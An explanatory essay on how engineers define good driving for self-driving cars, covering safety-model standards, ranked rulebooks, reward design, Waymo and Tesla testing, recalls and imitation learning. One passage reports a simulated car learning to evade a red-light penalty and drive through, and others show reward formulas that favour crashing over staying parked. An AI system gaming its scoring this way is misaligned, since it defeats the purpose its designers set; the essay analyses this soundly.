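Engineers have taken up the general approach. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to cover, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't set values for them, so a company that follows the standard still has to choose between, say, a following distance of 40 metres and one of 22.

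RSS improves on "reasonable and prudent" because people can now disagree about a braking rate and know exactly what follows from each choice, but they still have to choose one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restated parts of RSS in a formal logic of obligations and permissions, described the line between assertive and aggressive driving as depending on what a particular society accepts. A gap that seems normal in Naples may seem rude in Oslo. RSS also only limits how close the car may get to others. Within those limits, it does not determine whether the car should wait behind the delivery truck or go around it.

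### Ranking the rules

One way to deal with the truck is to decide in advance which rules the car should break when it can't follow them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the parts maker Aptiv. A "rulebook" is a set of rules, some of which rank above others.

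Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a possible course of events violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 kilometres per hour, the simplest version gives a score of zero if the car stays below the limit and one if it doesn't. Censi and colleagues found this not very useful because once the car has broken the limit, slowing down doesn't lower the score. They preferred to measure how long the car spends above the limit, perhaps multiplied by how far above it goes. For collisions with people, they suggested measuring the energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will at least brake as hard as possible.

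The software compares two paths on the rules where they differ. A path can be worse on one rule and still be chosen if it is better on a higher-ranked one. Suppose an obstacle is too close to stop for, and the adjacent lane is empty but lies across a double solid line. "Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", so these two rules and their ranking are enough to make the car cross the line, as most people would want.

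The rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. In an example from Censi and colleagues, much like our delivery truck, a car can wait behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within its lane, or cross the line to leave more room. Getting past the obstacle ranks highest, so waiting is the worst choice. But if the rulebook doesn't rank staying in the lane against keeping clear of obstacles, it doesn't settle which way to pass. The car would squeeze past if staying in the lane ranked higher, and cross the line if clearance did. Censi and colleagues saw these gaps as an advantage, because regulators could fix the priorities they cared about and leave the rest to developers.

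A single ranking can encode a contestable moral view. In another example from Censi and colleagues, the car must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve and hit an oncoming vehicle, in which case it would be at fault. Their rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Many people would agree with that, but the same ranking would also make the car choose a severe collision that was somebody else's fault over a mild one that was its own, and a passenger might reasonably object. Censi and colleagues thought that priorities between conflicting rules should ideally come from national regulation after public debate, but few countries have debated anything this specific.

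Strict ranking also lets any gain on a higher rule, however small, outweigh any loss on a lower one. If clearance ranks above lane-keeping and the software measures clearance in centimetres, the car would have to swing across the road to gain one more centimetre. Engineers can prevent this with a threshold, such as ignoring any clearance beyond a metre, but then they have to choose the threshold.

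Uncertainty makes this worse. The examples above compare paths with known outcomes, but a real car can only estimate how likely each outcome is. Every trip carries a small risk of collision, so if "minimise the risk of collision" strictly outranks "reach the destination", the car should never set out. A usable rulebook therefore needs a level of risk below which the car may proceed, and we have already seen how hard that is to set for a single left turn.

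### Scoring a drive

Engineers can avoid absolute priorities by giving each consideration a weight and adding everything up. The car might earn points for progress and lose them for harsh braking, crossing lines or hitting things. In reinforcement learning, this formula is called a reward function. The software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually shifts towards those that raise its total score. Conventional planning software uses the same sort of formula with the signs reversed, which is called a cost.

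The definition of good driving now depends entirely on the weights, and it is easy to get them badly wrong. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points for a crash, a penalty that may look severe to the person who sets it. A parked car scores zero, but so, on average, does a car that crashes every 100 kilometres. A car that crashes every 200 kilometres scores higher than both.

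In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could work out how the reward function, the formula that scores the car's driving, would score a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

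They then calculated how often a car could crash before each formula scored it no better than a parked one. They also made a rough estimate of the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under even the strictest of the nine formulas, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score as well as a parked car.

These results are less damning than they sound, because the researchers were training software in simulators, and one of the nine projects was a racing game, which Knox and colleagues said nobody should judge by real-world standards. But the papers had appeared at leading conferences and in respected journals, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake. All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they arrived at their formulas had picked weights, watched what the software learned, and adjusted the weights until they liked the result.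 That procedure can produce decent driving in the situations the team watches, but it gives no assurance about other situations.

### Why a bigger penalty is not enough

The obvious fix is to raise the penalty for a crash. Human drivers have one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles, or about 480,000 kilometres. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 480,000 points per crash, a car that crashes as often as people do will average zero, the same as a parked car. Any car that crashes more often will score worse than if it had stayed parked.

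Software that has just started learning, however, crashes constantly. If every crash subtracts 480,000 points, the software may soon learn that not moving is its best option, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested two ways around it. Engineers can start with software that already drives fairly well, perhaps because it was trained to copy people, or they can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

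A large penalty for a rare event also makes the score very noisy. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) showed that the variance of the score grows with pr², where p is the probability of an accident and r is the penalty. A 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, and at the human crash rate about one such trip in 48,000 ends in a crash. The standard deviation of the score is then about 2,200 points, 220 times what the trip earns. To measure the crash rate to within roughly 10%, the software needs about 100 crashes, or 4.8 million trips, and it has to keep measuring because its driving changes as it learns.

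The 2016 paper concluded that no numerical trick would fix this and that the system needed a different design. It proposed using learning for comfort and strategy, such as choosing which cars to overtake, and enforcing safety through fixed constraints outside the learned part. This amounts to going back to rules for the most important decisions.

A single crash penalty is crude because it treats a scraped bumper like a death. Knox and colleagues considered expressing everything in money, which would at least give the different items a common unit. Governments already do this for some decisions. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued small reductions in many people's risk of dying at $11.6 million per death prevented.

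At the 2024 American death rate, valuing each death at $11.6 million works out to about 14 cents per mile. Suppose a mile of travel is worth a dollar more to the passenger than it costs to provide. If deaths are the only harm in the formula, the car should keep driving as long as its death rate is below about seven times the human rate. People may not want that from a robot. One could answer that society should demand more of a machine, or that $11.6 million is too low, but either answer means choosing another number on some other basis.

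Other parts of a trip are hard to score. Knox and colleagues looked at progress towards the destination. Measured by distance, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway makes as much progress as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but most passengers would much prefer the one that cancels. Obeying the law is also hard to score, because the penalties include fines, lost time and sometimes prison, and a fine does not account for the harm to other people. Engineers can try to learn the weights from human driving or human ratings instead of choosing them by hand, but they then need a way to tell whether the learned formula is right.

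### What researchers reward now

Companies say little about the exact formulas in their commercial cars, so the public evidence comes mainly from simulator research. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that used CARLA, a free driving simulator. The table shows how many papers the review cites for some of the reward terms. Most papers combine several terms.

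| Reward term | What it scores | Papers cited |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Penalty for hitting anything | About 70 |
| Speed | Staying near a target speed | About 60 |
| Lane position | Staying near the lane centre or planned path | About 40 |
| Heading | Pointing along the lane or route | About 30 |
| Goal | Reaching the destination | About 25 |
| Steering | Penalty for large or abrupt steering | About 20 |
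| Traffic violations | Penalty for running red lights and similar offences | 7 |
| Jerk | Penalty for sudden changes in acceleration | 4 |

Only 11 papers take traffic law into account, even counting the few that do so just by ending the simulated drive when the car commits an offence. Several of the popular terms, such as distance to the lane centre, are hints about how to drive and don't measure what passengers want from a trip. Knox and colleagues found such hints in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, including one that rewarded always steering straight and another that penalised changing lanes.

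Hints speed up learning because the software gets feedback throughout a trip, not just at the end. But hints can conflict with the purpose they are meant to serve. A penalty for leaving the lane centre discourages a car from going around the delivery truck, and a penalty for changing lanes discourages it from moving away from a drunk driver. Mathematical methods exist for adding hints without changing which behaviour scores best overall, but none of the eight papers with hints that Knox and colleagues studied in detail described using one.

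Some recent formulas still have low crash penalties. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car 1 point per unit of distance and deducted 40 for a crash. If the unit is a metre, a crash cancels out 40 metres of progress. Their trained car scored nearly 200 points on a run, so one that crashed halfway would probably still score well above a parked car. However, they were trying to train the software with less data and did not offer the formula as a standard for real roads.

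A low collision penalty doesn't always lead to reckless driving. In many simulators a crash ends the run, so the car also loses all the points it could have earned afterwards. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) normally combines a large collision penalty with frequent small rewards for sensible behaviour, but it reports that the software still learned to drive safely with the penalty set to zero, as long as the rewards stopped after a collision. Knox's parked-car test can therefore make a formula look more dangerous than the driving it produces. The test is still worth running, because the formula determines how the car trades a little risk against a little progress.

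Other researchers are trying to bring written rules back into the score. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses a formal language for describing how things change over time to write requirements such as keeping a safe distance from the nearest car. Software awards points based on whether the requirements are met, which makes it much easier to see why the car gained or lost points. But when there are several such tasks, the total is again a weighted sum, and Gómez Ruiz and colleagues say that defining rewards for complex objectives remains a challenge.

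Even stopping at a red light can be difficult to score. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) first penalised a simulated car for coming within a set distance of a red light or an occupied crossing without braking. The car learned to stop too early. When they shortened the distance, it found ways to avoid the penalty and drove through. They eventually replaced the distance rule with an invisible vehicle, which they placed at the stop line whenever the light changed or a pedestrian appeared. The car had already learned to follow other vehicles, so it stopped behind this one.

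To score following distance, Braoui and colleagues fitted a curve to 1,341 recorded cases of a human driver following another car. Their formula gives the most points for the gaps that people most often leave, between one and two seconds. At 20 metres per second, behind a car five metres long, it gives more than twice as many points for a gap of 22 metres as for one of 40.

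## What did companies build and collect to get around the problem?

Without a complete definition of good driving, companies limited where their cars would go, gave them detailed maps and extra sensors, and set up systems for finding mistakes and correcting them one at a time. Google spent $1.1 billion on its project between 2009 and 2015. Waymo then raised more than $11 billion by the end of 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026).

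### Maps and boundaries

Waymo's cars carry a detailed map of the streets they serve. At our unprotected left turn, the map gives the position of the stop line, the traffic lights and the oncoming lanes before the car arrives, even if a truck blocks the view. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls the map a "prior", a starting assumption that the sensors can correct. The onboard computer can then devote its processing to whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

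The map is least useful where the road has just changed. A construction crew can close a ramp overnight, and the first car to arrive has to detect that its map is wrong. Waymo updates its maps continuously, but a few thousand cars can't drive every street every hour.

Companies also choose which roads and conditions to leave out. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metropolitan areas with Waymo rides, only five of which had freeway rides before the company suspended freeway service in November. Tesla's limits are tighter. Its driverless rides mostly keep to small areas and low speeds, and stay off highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026).

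A company can restrict where and in what conditions its cars drive much faster than it can improve their software. When Waymo recalled its cars in the spring of 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, it had not finished a remedy. By 20 April it had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps on every affected car, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). These changes made the cars less likely to encounter floods but did not improve their ability to recognise them. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

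### Lidar, radar and cameras, or cameras alone

Waymo's newest equipment has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and several microphones, and can detect objects up to 500 metres away (Waymo, 2024). The cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar also works in the dark, and radar works through rain and fog. The microphones can often pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view.

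Overlapping sensors are valuable because they tend to fail in different conditions. Suppose the cameras and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Real failures are partly related, since heavy snow is bad for both, but the gain can still be large.

Tesla uses only cameras. Boshouwers reports in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Musk decided early on that lidar and radar were unnecessary and too expensive. Critics say that the sun can blind a camera, that fog or snow can block it, and that software has to infer distances that lidar measures directly. Tesla's defenders point out that people drive by sight, and argue that when two kinds of sensor disagree, the software has to work out which one is right.

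The cost argument is weaker than it was. New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) puts Waymo's latest system at under $20,000 per vehicle, less than half the cost of the previous one and about a quarter of what Google once paid for a single lidar. Waymo (2026) confirms that costs have fallen, partly because carmakers now put lidar in ordinary cars, but gives no price.

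Whether $20,000 is a lot depends on who owns the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's 3,000 vehicles were driving over four million miles a week in February, or about 69,000 miles a year each. Over four years, the equipment would cost Waymo about 7 cents a mile, compared with about 36 cents for a private owner driving the American average of 13,735 miles a year. That makes lidar fairly easy to justify on a taxi but much harder on a family car, and Tesla wanted one system for both.

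### Test drives

A safety driver lets a company try unfinished software in real traffic, but this is a slow way to find serious mistakes. Human drivers average 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes. At 20 miles an hour, a test car would need 15,000 hours to cover that distance, which is more than seven years of full-time work for one safety driver.

The safety driver also affects the result, because when she brakes, nobody sees what the car would have done next. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo claims that no amount of simulation, manual driving or supervised testing can replace experience with nobody at the wheel. This argument benefits Waymo, which has far more driverless experience than its American rivals, but the company is probably right that a nervous safety driver hides some of the car's mistakes.

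On a closed course, engineers can send a dummy into the road in front of the car a hundred times at exactly the same speed. One such site is Mcity in Michigan, which *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls the world's first purpose-built facility for testing connected and automated vehicles. Closed courses are good for checking basic abilities such as emergency braking. They are less useful for finding unexpected problems, because engineers have to think of a situation before they can stage it.

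### Searching the recordings

Real traffic contains situations that engineers don't expect, but nobody can watch millions of miles of video to find them. At a Tesla event in 2019, Karpathy described how the company had its customers' cars search for particular scenes and send back the images. One example was a bicycle carried on the back of a car, which the software had been counting as a separate vehicle. Engineers labeled the new images and retrained the software on them.

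Tesla's advantage is the size of its fleet. In February 2026 the company said owners had driven more than 8 billion miles with its supervised system, according to Stocktwits' *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*. Waymo had driven 270 million driverless miles by the end of June. An event that happens once every 10 million miles would have occurred about 800 times for Tesla's customers and about 27 times for Waymo's driverless cars.

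Those 800 recordings are less informative than they sound, because a person was responsible for the car in every one. If the owner took over, the recording shows what the owner did, which may not have been wise. Waymo's 27 cases show what its software did with nobody there to take over. Software also has to find the events, and a search for bicycles on cars won't find a kind of mistake that nobody has thought to look for.

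### One event, thousands of versions

Engineers can reuse recordings in a simulator. The simplest method is an open-loop test, which compares the software's planned actions with what happened in the recording. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the software does, so if it plans to brake earlier, the car behind doesn't react. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car carries out the software's plan and the other road users respond.

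If a driver cuts across a Waymo on the freeway, engineers can rerun the event with ten speeds for the other car, ten distances and ten levels of braking, for 1,000 versions in all. Adding dusk and darkness makes 3,000. Some versions will be harmless and others impossible to survive, but those in between show where the software starts to fail.

Waymo reported about 2.5 billion simulated miles in 2017. By July 2018 it had reached 5 billion and was adding about 8 million a day, according to *Waymo self driving cars 8 million miles testing*, a copy of a news report from that month. The newest figure, from Waymo in August 2026, is "tens of billions", but it is unclear whether this is a total or a weekly number. Many of these miles are variations on the same few seconds of road, so they are less useful than the same number of real miles.

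The newest simulators can also invent scenes. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) announced its World Model, which produces matching camera images and lidar readings. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can take a recorded drive and change the route, the weather or the behaviour of other road users, or describe a new scene in words. Waymo's examples included an elephant, a tornado and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

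Within three months, real floods had forced Waymo to restrict its cars and then pause service in two states. Perhaps Waymo had not yet trained or tested its software on many such scenes. In any case, generating a picture of a flood is much easier than making sure a car will recognise a real one and turn around.

### What a simulator can measure

Sun and colleagues built TeraSim, a free traffic simulator, partly to estimate how often a self-driving car will crash. Its simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians sometimes do dangerous things, such as running a red light or cutting in. To save time, the simulator makes these events more frequent when they are likely to test the car, then corrects for the added frequency when estimating the crash rate.

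Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the car crashes one time in ten. That is one crash per million miles. If the simulator makes cut-ins 1,000 times as common, the car will crash about once every 1,000 simulated miles. Counting each crash as a thousandth of a crash gives the correct crash rate after far less driving. According to Sun and colleagues, the method reduces the driving needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

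They tried this on the planning software in Autoware, a free self-driving system, and gave it perfect information about its surroundings so that sensor errors couldn't cause crashes. In about 6,000 test runs, it had an estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. They calculated that this was about 2,000 times the human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles. That human rate counts each crash once, however many vehicles are involved. Counting each vehicle separately raises it to about 3.3 per million miles, which makes Autoware's rate roughly 1,300 times as high.

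The result covers one open-source planner and can't be applied to Waymo or Tesla. It also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. If real drivers cut in five times as often as simulated ones, the estimate for that kind of crash will be five times too low. The estimate also leaves out any danger that nobody has put in the simulator, however common it is on the road. Simulation is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same software, because many of the simulator's errors will affect both.

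To check realism, Sun and colleagues fitted their simulated traffic to recordings of real driving. They then adjusted how often people in the simulation did dangerous things until the overall crash rate and the mix of crashes matched real records. This is sensible, but it mostly tests how people behave around other people, and a driver may react differently to a self-driving car that stops for no obvious reason.

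Simulators that generate video are harder to check. Sun and colleagues warned that they look convincing but often get road users' behaviour and vehicle physics wrong, especially in longer scenes. Waymo acknowledged in 2026 that longer scenes are harder to simulate, but said a more efficient version of its model could handle them. Its announcement included many impressive videos but no measurements of accuracy. One convincing test would be to use the simulator to predict a new service's crash rate before it opens, then compare the prediction with the actual rate.

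Even with an accurate simulator, people still have to judge the driving. In one TeraSim run, a car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly. The car behind ran into it. Under Mobileye's rules, the driver behind would be to blame. Sun and colleagues agreed that Autoware was not the main cause, but thought it should have sped up sooner or not stopped at all.

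### From one failure to the next release

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how these tools work together. The dates below come from recall documents and news reports. The steps between them come from Waymo's description of how it handles failures in general.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the events the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). To find such cases, Waymo uses rider complaints and a program it calls the Critic, which flags bad driving in recordings from the fleet.

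Other software then labels the recordings so engineers can collect similar cases. Waymo generates a better response to each event (here, perhaps staying on the freeway and missing the exit) and uses it to retrain the driving software. The simulator runs the new version through the event, and the Critic checks whether it drives better.

Engineers also have to check that a fix hasn't broken anything else. A car that has learned to avoid cones might stop on the freeway for one that has fallen off a truck. Engineers look for such side effects, called regressions, by rerunning old tests with the new software, but these tests can miss things. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the affected software in Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses began with the release of 20 August, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Waymo found it through monitoring after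 a car moved off in front of a bus on 22 September, and the affected versions ended with the release of 5 November.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, but on 18 May seven of its cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo then stopped all freeway rides. On 8 June its safety board voted to recall 3,871 vehicles, and on 16 June Waymo began installing new software (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Freeway rides resumed in July.

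On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that earlier fixes had not stopped the problem. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

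The loop had worked as designed but had not solved the problem, perhaps because no two closures look alike. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said something similar about school buses in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). She said the company had released an update, but it had not completely fixed the problem because each situation with a bus is different.

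The design of the loop may also hide some mistakes. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving software could be "grading its own homework". But it builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model processes an arrangement of cones incorrectly, the Critic may rate driving through them as good.

### Help from a distance

Companies also rely on staff who assist the cars remotely. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car.

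Tesla lets its remote staff do more. It told a Senate inquiry that they can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies in that inquiry refused to say how often their staff help. A California figure has since become available for Waymo, whose staff help about once every 200 miles. If that rate held nationwide, each of the 70 people would have handled between one and two requests an hour in February.

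This arrangement is far cheaper than putting a driver in every car, but it works well only if the cars need help at different times. During a San Francisco power cut, many needed it at once. Communication is also delayed. Waymo told Markey's office that the delay for its overseas staff averages 250 milliseconds each way. A question and answer therefore take at least half a second, during which a car at 34 miles per hour travels about 7.5 metres. That is fast enough for advising a stopped car, but too slow for preventing a crash.

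Remote staff also make mistakes. In one case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can refuse a path that runs into a wall, but it probably can't always recognise a wrong answer about a school bus, because it requests help when it can't reliably judge the situation itself.

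### Two strategies

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar, microphones | Cameras |
| Driverless miles | 270 million by June 2026 | 3.11 million from January to mid-October 2026 |
| Supervised miles by customers | None, as it doesn't sell cars | Over 8 billion by February 2026 |
| Remote staff | Advise; one US team can move a stopped car | Can drive the car at up to 10 mph |

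AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives Tesla's own figure for its driverless miles, which excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board.

Waymo uses expensive cars and prepares carefully in each city, which has let it remove the driver sooner and on a much larger scale than Tesla. Tesla collects recordings from its customers' cars all over the country at little extra cost. If cameras alone turn out to be enough, it could expand very quickly with cars that are cheaper to build.

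So far the evidence favours Waymo, at least for driverless operation. Even with 8 billion supervised miles, Tesla has still had to start in small areas at low speeds, much as Waymo did. Cameras may not be the obstacle, since Tesla may be cautious or still have problems in its planning software. Waymo's construction-zone failures would probably have been hard to prevent with more sensors, because the cars that drove between the cones seem to have detected them but had trouble understanding what they meant.

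### Whether this solves the specification problem

Better sensors and maps mostly improve what a car knows about its surroundings. A company still has to decide what the car should do with that knowledge. In the construction-zone recall, Waymo said the software might have failed to recognise the zone, or might have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the software apparently ranked two sensible aims in the wrong order, which is the kind of mistake that rulebooks were supposed to prevent.

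Waymo has tuned the Critic to detect jerky turns and uncomfortable braking as well as unsafe and illegal driving, so someone has had to decide what is bad enough to flag. A separate system in the car checks each planned path against traffic laws and physical limits and can block it. These programs contain much of Waymo's working definition of good driving, spread across training examples, test results and rules. This is more practical than writing the whole definition in advance, but harder for an outsider to inspect.

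Companies can avoid part of the problem by limiting where and in what conditions their cars drive. A taxi service that stays off freeways can still be useful. This approach works well when a company can identify difficult conditions beforehand, such as freeways or forecast heavy rain. It works much less well for school buses and police officers, because they can appear on almost any street.

Before Waymo's cars return to the freeway, California now wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can simulate thousands of variations of the November incidents and continue testing with specialists at the wheel. Someone will still have to decide how many closures the cars must handle correctly and how varied those closures must be.

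## Can a machine learn good driving by copying people?

With imitation learning, engineers don't need a formula for a safe gap between cars if they have recordings of the gaps ten thousand drivers chose. The idea dates back to at least the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small neural network that followed a road using a camera and a laser range finder.

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. While a person drives, the car records the scene and the driver's actions several times a second. A neural network takes each recorded scene and produces an action, such as a steering angle or a path for the next few seconds. Training software compares this action with the driver's and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. After millions of adjustments, engineers test the network on recordings they left out of training. If it matches those drivers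 too, they let it control a car.

A competent person's driving led to every situation in the recordings, but once the network is in control, its own actions determine what situation it has to handle next.

### Small errors grow

Suppose the network steers slightly too far left, and the car is now 30 centimetres from the middle of the lane. Careful drivers rarely drift that far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The network's next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and may take the car further left, where there are even fewer examples.

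Suppose the network picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations a human driver meets, and each step of a drive carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that over T steps, the network's expected total penalty can exceed the driver's by as much as T²ε.

Suppose a system makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 100,000 wrong, or about one every three hours. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions, so a car that recovers at once from every mistake averages 0.006 wrong decisions per drive. If the car never recovers, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. In drives with a mistake, the first one comes about halfway through on average, which makes about 300 decisions wrong. The average over all drives is then 1.8, half the theorem's upper limit of 3.6. In a ten-minute drive, the average rises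 tenfold, to 0.06, for the car that recovers and nearly a hundredfold, to about 176, for the car that doesn't.

Real cars are somewhere in between, because a driver who drifts 30 centimetres can usually steer back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that the total error grows only in proportion to T if mistakes are quick to correct and the software makes few of them in the situations its own driving leads to. To train for those situations, they proposed DAgger. The software drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation that results, and engineers add the answers to the training data, retrain the software and repeat.

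DAgger was tested on a racing game, where crashes do no harm. On a real road, someone would have to let the car head for a ditch to find out what it should do there. Safety drivers provide a little of this information when they take over, but their job is to keep the car out of such situations.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the error doesn't have to grow with T². It grows only in proportion to T if engineers train the network to give a high probability to the driver's action, the driver always does the same thing in the same situation, and one network handles every step. But *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes such results as ill-suited to continuous control, which includes steering and braking. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning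 when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look easy to control.

That proof concerns the worst cases. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, a simulated walking robot with continuous movements did no worse relative to its teacher on longer walks than on shorter ones. The theory explains why an imitator might drift off the road after matching its recordings almost perfectly, but it doesn't predict how often a particular car will.

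### The wrong cue

A network can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the windshield and dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. If a pedestrian steps out while that network is driving, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, and the car keeps going. The second network has less information, but because it can't rely on the light, it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

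De Haan and colleagues also pointed to an earlier experiment in a realistic video game, *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received an overhead view of the road, and the other received the same view plus the car's recent path. The second network was better at predicting human driving it hadn't been trained on. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the first did and averaged 6.5 collisions to the first's 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so I would not put much weight on the exact ratio, but the extra information clearly hadn't produced a better driver.

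Past motion is probably the most common false cue. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds for a gap before turning left, and the car records ten decisions a second. The rule "do what you did a tenth of a second ago" gets 299 of the 300 decisions right and fails only when the driver pulls out. A network that learns this rule will score very well on the recording but never make the turn when it drives. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

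Engineers can hide the misleading input, but they first have to know which input it is. Hiding a car's recent motion also removes information that is useful for driving. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with many subsets of its inputs, then found the best subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert. Both methods need information beyond the original recordings.

### What the recordings leave out

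Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few emergencies. A network that has never been trained on an example of a car skidding towards a barrier has nothing to copy when its own car skids. Hiring better drivers makes this worse, because they rarely get into trouble and so rarely demonstrate how to recover.

Data from ordinary drivers contains more near-crashes to learn from, but also more bad habits. If most people on a street drive at 40 miles per hour in a 35 zone, a system that copies them accurately will also drive at 40. Engineers can remove speeding from the data fairly easily, because the limit is a number. To remove reckless left turns that happened not to cause a crash, they have to define a reckless turn, and they had hoped to avoid writing such definitions by copying people.

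Averaging drivers' choices can produce a bad plan even when every driver is sensible. Suppose half the drivers behind a stopped delivery truck wait, and the other half cross the line and go around. A network trained to minimise its average distance from all their paths may plan one halfway between, which would hit the corner of the truck. Developers can avoid this by having the network give a probability to each possible path. The software still has to pick a path, and the most common choice isn't necessarily the best.

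### Thirty million examples

Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) ran into several of these problems in *ChauffeurNet*. They trained a network on about 30 million examples, equal to roughly 60 days of continuous driving. To make the task easier, they gave it a simplified view from above, with the lanes, traffic lights and route drawn in and other road users shown as boxes. The network produced a path for the next two seconds, and separate software did the steering and braking.

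Sixty days of continuous driving is less experience than it sounds. At an average of 20 miles per hour, it comes to about 29,000 miles, and an ordinary driver has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a police-reported crash over that distance. The training data contained no collisions.

Pure imitation handled stop signs, red lights and simple lane-following, but it sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it. Bansal and colleagues made several changes:

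- They hid the car's past motion in half the examples, because the network could otherwise learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down.
- They altered some recordings by moving the car up to half a metre and turning it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back to where the driver had gone.
- They added penalties for overlapping with other road users or leaving the road. Some of the altered paths ended in artificial collisions, which gave the network examples to learn from.
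- For a random half of the examples, they switched off the imitation score altogether and trained on the penalties and related tasks.

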